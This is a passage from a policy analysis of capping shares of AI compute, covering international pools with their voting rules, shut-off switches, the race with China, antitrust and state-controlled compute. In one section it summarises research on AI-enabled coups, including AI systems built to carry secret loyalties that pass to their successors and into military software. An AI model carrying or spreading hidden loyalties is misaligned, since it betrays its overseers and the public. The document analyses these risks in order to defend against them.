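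Governments have so far asked for much less than pooled compute. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Testing would leave the chips with their current owners. China also has an alternative to joining an American-led project late and on American terms. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create an intergovernmental AI body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

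### Who could decide what in the Intelsat plan

Under the Intelsat plan, a country's votes would match its equity. The United States would have 52%, and the eight other founders would split 15%, an average of just under 2% each. Countries that kept to the training limit would receive another 10%, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could also buy some of it, but their shares would carry no votes.

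Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could make these alone, because the other members would have at most 48% of the votes between them.

The draft treaty would require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including choosing the company that develops AGI, setting limits on the AI's goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and amending the treaty. Its list of major decisions does not include the size or timing of training runs, or changes to the 10^27 threshold. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore order a much larger training run over the objections of every other member. A safety policy that needed two-thirds support might restrain it, depending on the policy's terms.

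To win a major vote when all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points:

52% + 15% = 67%

The other eight founders could supply just enough votes if they all agreed. If one of average size refused, the United States would have to find support among the later members and the countries outside the project, which could have up to 33% of the votes.

Forethought's main proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Any four of the other founders could then block a decision, even if they had only 7 or 8% of the votes. This is the smaller founders' strongest protection, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

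The omission matters because the American share of the votes could rise above two-thirds. If companies bought the whole of the final 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. It would also have this power on the first day if the project opened before selling any of the 23% and unsold shares carried no votes.

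The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether countries outside the project would vote with their 10%, since it lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If they could not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points for the United States to reach two-thirds of the votes. Either adding the six-founder condition to the treaty or requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, would solve the problem.

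### How the American share fell in the original Intelsat

The United States once accepted limits of this kind, and later gave up its voting majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements that the United States signed in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes were allocated by expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

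Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points of support from members other than the United States. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

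Under Forethought's AI plan, the United States would need almost the same share of the other members' votes as it did in 1964. It needed 12.5 of their 39.9 points then, or 31%. Under the plan, with all the equity voting, it would need 14.7 of the other 48 points, also about 31%.

The 1964 agreements were temporary, and the United States had promised to renegotiate them. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also began to transfer management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run Intelsat from the start. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

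Forethought's plan would likewise be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in 1964 American officials expected their technical lead to shrink, so they agreed to have less influence later in return for a quick start and control over the early decisions. If the United States expected AGI to widen its lead, as Forethought acknowledges it might, it would have less reason to make that trade.

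American allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites, because the United States could have built a satellite system without foreign technology but depends on foreign suppliers for its AI chips. Their leverage would be greatest before the pool had its chips. They would find it harder to insist on better terms once the United States had enough chips or could make them at home.

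### The pool as the largest holder of compute

A pool meant to stop anyone from dominating AI would control an enormous amount of compute. A pool with only the compute that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025 would have held about 30% of the world's stock, more than any company owned. A law that capped any single holder at 20% would have to exempt it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of the states that created it.

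The Intelsat plan would also give the United States a controlling 52% stake in the pool. If a country cap used the 25% ownership test from the Vanderbilt cloud bill, the whole pool would count as American, including the data centres in Japan and Germany.

A single project would also have no competitor to catch its mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a project under direct US government control and warns that it could damage national security more than the status quo does if it were not cautious and secure enough. An international project would run the same risk, with more governments involved and more staff to vet.

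The strength of this objection depends on what would happen without a pool. Forethought argues that several democracies are less likely than one to slide into dictatorship, because each would fear the others and demand checks on them. A pool would spread control more widely than a US government takeover of AGI development would, but it would concentrate control compared with letting several private companies keep competing under regulation. Forethought lists this concentration among the disadvantages of its own plan.

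The Oxford blueprint largely avoids the objection because it would add a third centre of AI development without closing the other two. For the same reason, it would do little to end the race. A pool could stop its members and outsiders from competing only if it controlled most frontier compute, and that control would also make it dangerous.

### If the United States seized its half

Forethought's plan would put half the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Two safeguards are meant to deter the American government from taking over the half on its soil:

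- **Split weights.** If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.
- **Shut-off switches.** The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the data centres.

If American officials took over the sites in Texas and Indiana, the other founders could shut those sites down and keep running the ones abroad. The United States would have one part of the encrypted weights and would need five more to decrypt the model. Any six of the eight other founders could still decrypt it without American help. If both safeguards worked, the United States would have many disabled chips and no access to the project's best model.

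Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside its processors. A government that entered the data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights, unless the hardware kept them encrypted everywhere outside the processors.

A government with physical possession of the chips could look for ways to bypass or replace the shut-off switch, so the switch might only delay it. A switch that is too easy to use would also be a threat. If one founder could act alone, New Zealand, with about 2% of the votes, could halt the whole project, and so could a hacker who broke into its systems. The IOCCR proposal suggests requiring about 30% of members, or nine governments in a group of 30. That would prevent one hostile government from shutting everything down and a majority from shielding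 a dangerous project.

Neither safeguard would affect American chips outside the pool. One million H100-equivalents, about a fifteenth of the American stock at the end of 2025, could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about twelve days at half their peak 8-bit speed. The United States would probably also have most of the engineers who had built the project's models. Even if the safeguards stopped it from stealing the pool's model, it could still leave and train its own.

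### National deterrence

The IOCCR proposal tries to solve this by leaving governments able to use force. If a country disabled the switches and kept its chips running, others could respond with trade restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally missile strikes. The organisation would put its data centres far from cities to limit casualties. Governments would control these weapons, so they could also use them against the organisation if someone captured it.

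Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But neither host country has nuclear weapons. A strike on a site in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat might not be credible. The case for the IOCCR answers that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, and that missiles would come only after milder measures had failed. Still, a government that expected its AI project to decide the balance of power might react far more strongly than Russia did.

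Deterrence also depends on other countries having time to respond. In 1946, a country that seized atomic plants would still have had to produce material and build bombs, which would have given others that time. A government that captured a data centre with a working model could use the model the same day. If the weights stayed encrypted, it would first have to train a new model, and other countries would have weeks or months to act. The threat of force is therefore much more useful if the technical safeguards hold.

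It would also protect members unequally. France or Britain could threaten an American data centre in a way that New Zealand could not, so small countries would depend on the shared switches and on the willingness of stronger members to act for them.

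## The case against capping shares at all

Many people oppose any cap on compute shares. Some fear that a country that capped its own companies would lose its technological lead. Others argue that a large share of compute harms nobody by itself, or that governments should regulate who owns AI companies and how people use AI, rather than how much compute anyone holds.

### Losing the lead to China

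In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". He also rejected an international agency for AI and said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before on similar grounds, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).

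A moratorium goes much further than a share cap, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that restricts American companies and leaves Chinese ones free to grow. Even some advocates of slower development accept this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

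The lead matters most if AI takes over AI research, which Amodei thinks has started to happen. A company short of compute would then improve its models more slowly, and each weaker model would contribute less to building the next. Repealing the cap later would not recover the lost time. If the diminishing returns that Parrack describes hold throughout, a leading American laboratory's research speed would fall from about 1.9 times a Chinese rival's to about 1.7 times if it lost a fifth of its compute, and to about 1.3 times if it lost half.

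A cap that narrowed the gap between the leading American companies could also make each of them less willing to pause for safety tests. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) counts this among the possible drawbacks of having several competing developers.

### Caps that move compute and caps that shrink it

The argument is weak against a cap that only moves compute from one American company to another. If a 20% cap made Google sell 1 million H100-equivalents to other American companies, the national total would stay the same. Google would still have 4 million, more than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates the whole of China can use.

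A much lower cap could hurt even if the national total stayed the same, because the largest training run depends on how much compute one developer can bring together. A 5% cap on use would have limited every developer to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well below the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. A single Chinese project using all of the country's compute would have nearly three times as much as the cap would allow any American company.

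A freeze on the largest companies is harder to judge. If chip factories are working at full capacity, other customers would buy the chips that Google could not. If those customers were American, the American total would barely change. If money is the constraint, those chips might never be built. Under a 10% cap, the five hyperscalers together could hold at most half of the world's stock, compared with the 71% they owned at the end of 2025. The difference is 4.2 million H100-equivalents, about five times what the cloud company CoreWeave owned at the time. Smaller American companies would struggle to finance that much quickly, so some of it would probably go abroad.

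The argument fully applies to a limit on all American construction. If the United States has ten times China's compute, a rule that left it with 30% less would reduce the ratio to 7 to 1. A treaty setting parity between the two countries would end the American lead by design.

### How much a domestic rule could cost

American export policy affects the balance with China far more than most domestic AI rules would. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post using figures from late 2025, estimates that the disclosure and testing rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a frontier model. Independent audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1%. With both increases, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

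The same post cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. The ratio would fall to 10 to 1 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about 2 to 1 if the US government allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. A domestic rule would have to block about two-thirds of the compute the United States would add in a year to lower the ratio as much as smuggling does.

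Disclosure rules burden companies much less than an order to stop buying chips, so the 1 to 2% estimate doesn't apply to a share cap. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that stricter rules could slow the United States substantially, which would matter more once China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. But the comparison suggests that better enforcement of export controls could offset the slowdown from a company cap. Amodei likewise wants the United States to keep its export controls while American companies slow down.

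It is also unclear how much a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that supporters of a decisive AI lead assert their case more than they demonstrate it. They rarely specify which capabilities they mean, how large the lead must be or how long it must last, and they tend to neglect manufacturing, energy and engineering talent, where China is strong. Bauschard's questions are hardest to answer if AI progresses steadily. If AI starts improving itself very quickly, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, and so could a cap that reduced it.

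### Size as a sign of success

Competition authorities generally object to a large company's conduct, and seldom to its size alone. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, described competition among developers of large language models as "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). As evidence, he said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing new models almost weekly.

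Ferguson saw more danger upstream, in chips, energy and construction. A company with a monopoly there could squeeze AI developers, and another might gain control of a bottleneck by buying its rivals. Asked whether four or five major laboratories were enough, Ferguson declined to give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. On this view, the FTC should go after illegal conduct and harmful acquisitions wherever they occur. A limit on how many chips a developer may use would not address a monopoly in chipmaking.

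The economic case against using market share as a test of harm is older than AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a non-profit research centre, made this case in comments on Canada's draft merger guidelines. Canadian law now presumes that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to prove otherwise.

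The centre argues that concentration is a poor guide to harm. A company with lower costs or a better product wins customers from weaker rivals, so concentration can rise while profit margins fall. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in the 1970s that large companies may earn high profits because they are efficient. Whether newcomers can enter the market matters more than concentration, since even a monopolist has to keep prices down if a competitor could easily replace it.

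The centre also believes that wrongly blocking a useful merger does more lasting harm than wrongly allowing a harmful one. Customers permanently lose the benefits of a blocked merger, but high prices after a harmful merger attract new competitors, so the harm tends to fade. The centre would therefore use market share only to decide which mergers to examine more closely.

This reasoning applies even more strongly against a fixed cap than against Canada's presumption, because a company could not escape the cap by proving it was harmless. A cloud company near its limit would also have little reason to cut prices, since it could not buy the chips to serve new customers.

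By the usual measures, compute isn't especially concentrated. If Google owned 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four hyperscalers split their 46% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 1,200. If Google then bought CoreWeave, its share would rise to just over 29% and the index to about 1,400. Even under the Canadian thresholds, which the centre considers too strict, the law would not presume that the deal was harmful.

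### What market tests leave out

The evidence on mergers mostly concerns prices, output and product quality. Many supporters of a compute cap worry instead about political and military power, which a company or government could gain without overcharging anyone. If regulators grouped compute by country, the American share alone would add more than 5,600 points to the concentration index, but competition law gives no reason to treat Amazon and Google as one firm just because they answer to the same government.

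Fierce competition over a dangerous product can itself be dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes. This argument weakens Ferguson's reassurance, but it also gives little support for a share cap, because a cap that kept five companies of similar size in the race could make them compete harder.

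The stronger reply is that a mistake could be irreversible. The centre expects market power to fade because competitors can enter. A group that used AI to take over a government could block competitors and anyone else who might remove it. Even a small chance of such an outcome would give regulators reason to act on weaker evidence than they would need in an ordinary merger case.

But nobody has shown at what share of compute this danger begins. A legislature could borrow Canada's approach and treat a large share as grounds for investigation. A company with more than 30% of the world's compute might then have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it bought more. That would keep most of the early warning a cap provides without forcing a harmless company to shrink.

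### Opening ownership to the world

Bostrom would spread ownership of the leading AI companies and let those companies keep as much compute as they need. Under this model, called open global investment, private companies would develop AGI within rules set by their home government. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. Bostrom suggests that any one foreign country, even one the home government considers a rival, might own up to 20% of a company.

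In one version of the model, several companies compete, much as they do now. In the other, a single company takes a large lead with government help. The US government might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust enforcement. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions. The single-company version would conflict with a compute cap, since one company could end up with most of the country's frontier compute.

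Bostrom prefers companies to a new international body mainly because property law already exists and investors broadly trust it. Governments could start at once, without years of treaty negotiations. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a financial reason to oppose a government takeover. A rival government with a stake in the leading company would share its profits and have some say in its decisions, so it might feel less pressure to race or sabotage the project.

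Bostrom compares this with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Share ownership worldwide scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal. The comparison also assumes that investors' influence matches their wealth.

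It might not. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes:

1% × 1,000 ÷ (1% × 1,000 + 99% × 1) = 91%

Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. But companies with powerful founders would probably resist. Foreign investors could then share in the profits from a quarter of the world's compute but have almost no control over it.

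The host government would also keep considerable power. It could stop the company from selling its best models abroad and use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first. American officials can already limit foreign investors' votes and access to information in companies that matter to national security. Bostrom acknowledges that an AI company could be more exposed to seizure than a defence contractor, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

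### Who might use AI to seize power

Limits on use would address dangerous behaviour directly, whoever owned the chips. The most detailed case for them is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a few people could use AI more capable than human experts to take over a country. Forethought considers the likeliest plotters to be the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It describes three developments that would help them:

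- **Personal loyalty.** Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their support.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems build a new generation that secretly served one person. That generation could pass on the same loyalty to its successors, including systems that the company later sold to the armed forces.
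- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Controlling a small part of an automated army might therefore be enough. A company could also plant secret loyalties in military software while holding a modest share of compute, so a 20% cap would not rule this out.

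Most of Forethought's recommendations would spread access and oversight. It says AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and independent auditors should check for such loyalties. It also says no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup, the armed forces should buy from several independent providers, and companies should protect their models even from their own senior executives.

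Forethought proposes sharing some capabilities more widely than others. It would normally make tools for planning and political strategy public, give hacking tools first to people defending critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise military research. In each case, more than one party would have access or be able to monitor those with access.

Quantity still matters under these rules. If an auditor had the same model as a company but only 10,000 H100-equivalents to the company's 1 million, the auditor could run one copy of the model for every hundred the company could run. Forethought warns against giving a few executives far more compute for AI research than anyone else has. It also advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to encourage separate companies at different stages of production. These steps would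 make it harder for one group to control most of the compute, without setting a limit on anyone's share.

### Limits on the government's own AI

Companies cannot easily police what governments do with AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that contracts often forbid suppliers from keeping records of how officials use their models, and that much of this use is secret. Legislators often lack the access and expertise to check it.

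Forethought proposes that Congress write rules for buying and using AI, especially in the armed forces, intelligence and policing. Agencies would have to log how they used AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software could flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in national security agencies could report abuses to Congress. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve an operation, restricting where the weapons can operate and limiting how much force one person can command.

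Congress could add some of these rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. A Defense Department directive is the only US policy governing autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought also wants legislators and judges to use AI more themselves, because otherwise they could not keep up with an executive branch that relied on AI.

### If a government ignores its own rules

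In September 2026 President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Rules on use are meant for when a leader's judgement fails, yet that leader may be able to repeal them, ignore them or dismiss the people who enforce them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards but argues for adopting them anyway. A government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI companies without the companies' agreement. Other officials and companies would have reason to resist because they would lose influence without the safeguards. Some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy.

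These reasons are persuasive for a leader who is tempted but cautious, and less so for one who has already decided to break the law. Such a leader could switch to a more compliant supplier or use emergency powers against a reluctant one. Logs and audits would expose the abuse, but someone would still have to act on the evidence. Several South Korean military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, but an automated force would refuse only if its designers had trained it to. A government with the model's weights and enough compute might be able to retrain it to obey.

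Safeguards that other parties control are harder to ignore. Like Forethought's Intelsat plan, Bostrom's model could include data centres abroad and shut-off switches in American ones. Bostrom's switches would let the chips run only while enough foreign governments kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, any six could shut them down by withholding theirs. The shutdown might last only until American officials found a way around the switch.

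A government could ignore or repeal a share cap too. But if the cap had been working for years, repealing it would leave the chips spread among different owners. A leader who wanted the chips would still have to take them from those owners, which would be difficult if many were beyond the country's reach.

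## Do these caps reach compute that governments own, fund or can take over?

A country cap covers a government's compute along with everyone else's, but company caps and supply caps can leave some of it out. How much they leave out depends on whether the state owns the chips, pays for them, directs their use or takes them over.

### Ownership: China's telecommunications carriers

China's three largest telecommunications companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run data centres across the country. The central government controls all three through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises about a hundred large companies.

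China Telecom's general manager said in September 2026 that the company had built 16 data-centre parks of around 100 megawatts each, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have more than 7 gigawatts of contracted capacity, almost three times the 2.5 gigawatts that *AI climate trajectories* projected for the whole of China in 2030. The China Mobile figure may be too high, because contracted capacity may include unbuilt sites and China Daily is a state newspaper quoting company managers. But it suggests that projections based on public disclosures could miss a lot of state-owned capacity.

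An American company cap would not apply to these carriers in China, and a Chinese one might not restrain them much. China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers state-owned companies, but it also commits the state to protecting lawful business in the industries it controls. The United States can refuse to sell the carriers chips, and the SCALE Act would count the chips they already have towards its 5% limit, but neither would stop them from buying chips from Huawei. A country cap would count every chip, whichever carrier or ministry owned it.

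### Finance: Gulf funds and American stakes

Gulf governments have invested public money in AI infrastructure through sovereign wealth funds. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists this money, cheap energy and permissive rules on where to build among the region's attractions for AI developers.

Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, which the sovereign fund Mubadala and the technology company G42 founded in 2024. MGX belongs to a $100 billion alliance that plans data centres in the United States and abroad, according to the AI publication Transformer. MGX is also working with Nvidia, the French developer Mistral AI and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, on what *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as Europe's largest data-centre campus. At home, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has agreed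 with the United States to build the largest AI campus outside America, according to The Cipher Brief.

Supply caps can limit the compute that Gulf governments finance at home, because the chips need American licences. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to build data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. But American export rules do not limit Emirati investment in data centres in Texas. A country cap based on location would count the chips in Texas as American and those at the campus in France as French, even though Abu Dhabi helped pay for both.

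An ownership test can also miss a large investor. If a state fund owned 20% of each of five companies, and each company had 1 million H100-equivalents, the fund's proportional share would be 1 million H100-equivalents. None of that would count as the fund's under the Vanderbilt bill, because each stake is below the bill's 25% threshold.

Ramzanali would also restrict ownership or control of American cloud providers by "foreign adversaries". That would affect Chinese state investors, but the official American list of adversaries does not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

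The US government has become an investor too. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts $26.7 billion in thirty deals since January 2025, including a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* counts 31 deals and calls the legal authority for them "murky". Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that no public securities filings exist for stakes in companies that are not publicly traded, such as the chip-equipment start-up xLight. A regulator enforcing a cap would therefore need its own power to demand the ownership records.

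These stakes are mostly in companies that make chips, minerals and other industrial goods, so they give the government little compute directly, but that could change. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving American sovereign funds a 5% stake (summarised in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Those stakes would fall below the 25% threshold. The 50% stakes that Senator Sanders proposed would exceed it, so the Treasury would count as holding the compute of every company involved. If his plan had covered only the five leading developers, the Treasury would have held about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting the chips those developers used.

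Governments can also pay for things data centres need without taking an ownership stake. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) explains that President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act in April 2026, one on electricity grids and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. By October the act's funds were going to projects such as a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). More power could help private companies run more chips, but the subsidy itself would not count towards any cap.

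The same part of the act authorises purchases and purchase commitments, so a future administration might try to use it to buy computing capacity. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the act in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of that was for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions.

### Direction: scheduling platforms and military contracts

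China's government is developing ways to direct chips it may not own. In September 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it could monitor computing power nationwide. According to China Daily, the ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) at the end of June, up 177% in a year, and plans to reach 9,800 by 2030. If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the June figure is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s.

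China Telecom's Xirang platform manages more than 118 exaflops, about 5% of the national total if both figures use the same measure. Xirang can move work between regions, types of chip and providers, so some of its capacity probably belongs to other companies. An ownership cap would count those chips only towards their owners. A test like the US spectrum cap's rule on management contracts could also count everything Xirang controlled towards China Telecom. The government's influence is harder to attribute, because a government can monitor a data centre without deciding who uses it.

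The US government directs private AI mainly through contracts. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Defense Department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A company that accepts the clause keeps its chips and its model but can no longer restrict which lawful military tasks the model performs.

Governments can also affect compute through emergency powers over electricity. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October 2026 order authorised a power distributor to make large customers switch to back-up supplies if the grid came under strain. A data centre without enough back-up power would have to slow down or stop.

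Directing how compute is used does not change a country's total, so it does not affect a country cap. A company cap could cover the scheduling platform if the law counted controlling compute as holding it. It would be a poor way to limit contract terms or emergency power orders, because these can affect a company of any size.

### Commandeering: the Defense Production Act

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials gave the company a Friday deadline to accept the government's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

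Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains what the act's first title lets the president do:

- **Jump the queue.** Agencies regularly use the act to put their orders ahead of a company's other business, including orders for software.
- **Impose a contract.** The president can require a company to accept an order that it would rather refuse.
- **Allocate.** The president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the power since.

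The dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether the government can demand a product that a company does not sell. Rozenshtein thinks a court could rule either way on an order to supply Claude without contractual restrictions, and that an order to retrain the model would be harder to defend. The act's default regulations let a company refuse to supply something it does not normally offer.

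An order for computing power would have a stronger legal basis, because cloud companies already sell it. The Pentagon could order the use of 100,000 chips from Amazon, and Amazon would have to fill that order ahead of other customers'. If the government wanted all the clusters that a developer had reserved for its own research, it would probably have to rely on the little-used allocation power, whose mention of "facilities" would support its case.

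The act does not let the president take ownership of a data centre. Its original second title included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order, but the law refers to "articles or materials", which may not include cloud services.

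Rozenshtein argues that a credible threat could be enough to change a company's behaviour without a government win in court, and notes that other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act. According to Lawfare, it instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned the company's products across the government. These measures denied Anthropic government business but did not give the government control of the company's chips.

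A company cap does little against these powers. If Google's chips were split among five owners, the president would have to send five orders instead of one, and each new owner might have less money to fight the order in court. American supply caps do not apply to the US government. A country cap, by contrast, limits how much compute there is for a government to take.

Moving chips abroad changes which governments can take them. If an American company owned a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the US government could still give the company orders but could not easily enforce them on site, whereas the Emirati government could. Brookings warns that host countries, including close allies, may have legal powers to make operators disclose data or change how they run a site. Two governments can therefore have power over the same data centre, which is another reason to count it towards both.

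### Why competition law does not cover most state compute

If Congress added a share cap to existing American antitrust law, federal agencies would be exempt. The Sherman Act of 1890 applies to "persons", which includes companies but not the US government. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that made mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to monopolize their production. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the company could not sue the Postal Service under antitrust law because it was part of the federal government and not a separate person. The court cited the Postal Service's public duties and lack of a profit motive. An Energy Department laboratory with 100,000 AI chips would have an even stronger claim to be part of the government.

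Congress can close this gap. In 2006 it made the Postal Service a "person" under antitrust law where the Service competes with private companies. In a compute cap, Congress could likewise define a holder to include every federal department and agency, and specify whether to count them separately or together.

Enforcement would be harder, because the Justice Department would have to sue another part of the same executive branch. Congress could instead forbid agencies to spend money on more chips once their combined stock reached a limit. Federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not authorised can face criminal penalties. But a spending limit would not stop the president from issuing emergency orders to private data centres.

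European competition law is broader in some respects because it applies to "undertakings", meaning any body engaged in economic activity, public or private. That would include a state-owned cloud company, but probably not a ministry that bought chips for its own use. In *FENIN* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that Spanish public bodies were not acting as undertakings when they bought medical supplies for a free health service.

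A regulator must also decide whether several state-owned companies count as one holder. The European Commission faced this question when the French utility EDF and China General Nuclear Power (CGN) agreed to build nuclear power stations together in Britain. The Commission could review the deal only if both sides had large enough sales in the EU, and CGN's own sales were too small. In March 2016 the Commission decided that CGN did not set its strategy independently of SASAC, the Chinese government body that oversees state-owned companies, so it added the sales of other Chinese state-owned energy companies to CGN's. It then reviewed and approved the deal.

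By the same reasoning, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom would count as one holder of compute, since SASAC supervises all three. Grouping them suits a cap meant to limit state power, because a government able to coordinate three companies in a crisis can use all their chips. The carriers could object that they compete for customers and make many decisions separately, but this matters less for such a cap than in an ordinary merger case, where the question is whether prices will rise.

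The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives foreign governments further protection. It generally bars American courts from hearing cases against foreign states or companies in which they directly own a majority. An exception covers commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States. Renting servers to American customers would normally qualify, but running a military cluster in China would not.

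Courts are also reluctant to judge how other governments manage strategic resources. A machinists' union sued the oil-exporting countries of OPEC for fixing prices, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1981, partly because a ruling could have interfered with American foreign policy. A lawsuit over a foreign government's share of compute would probably be dismissed too.

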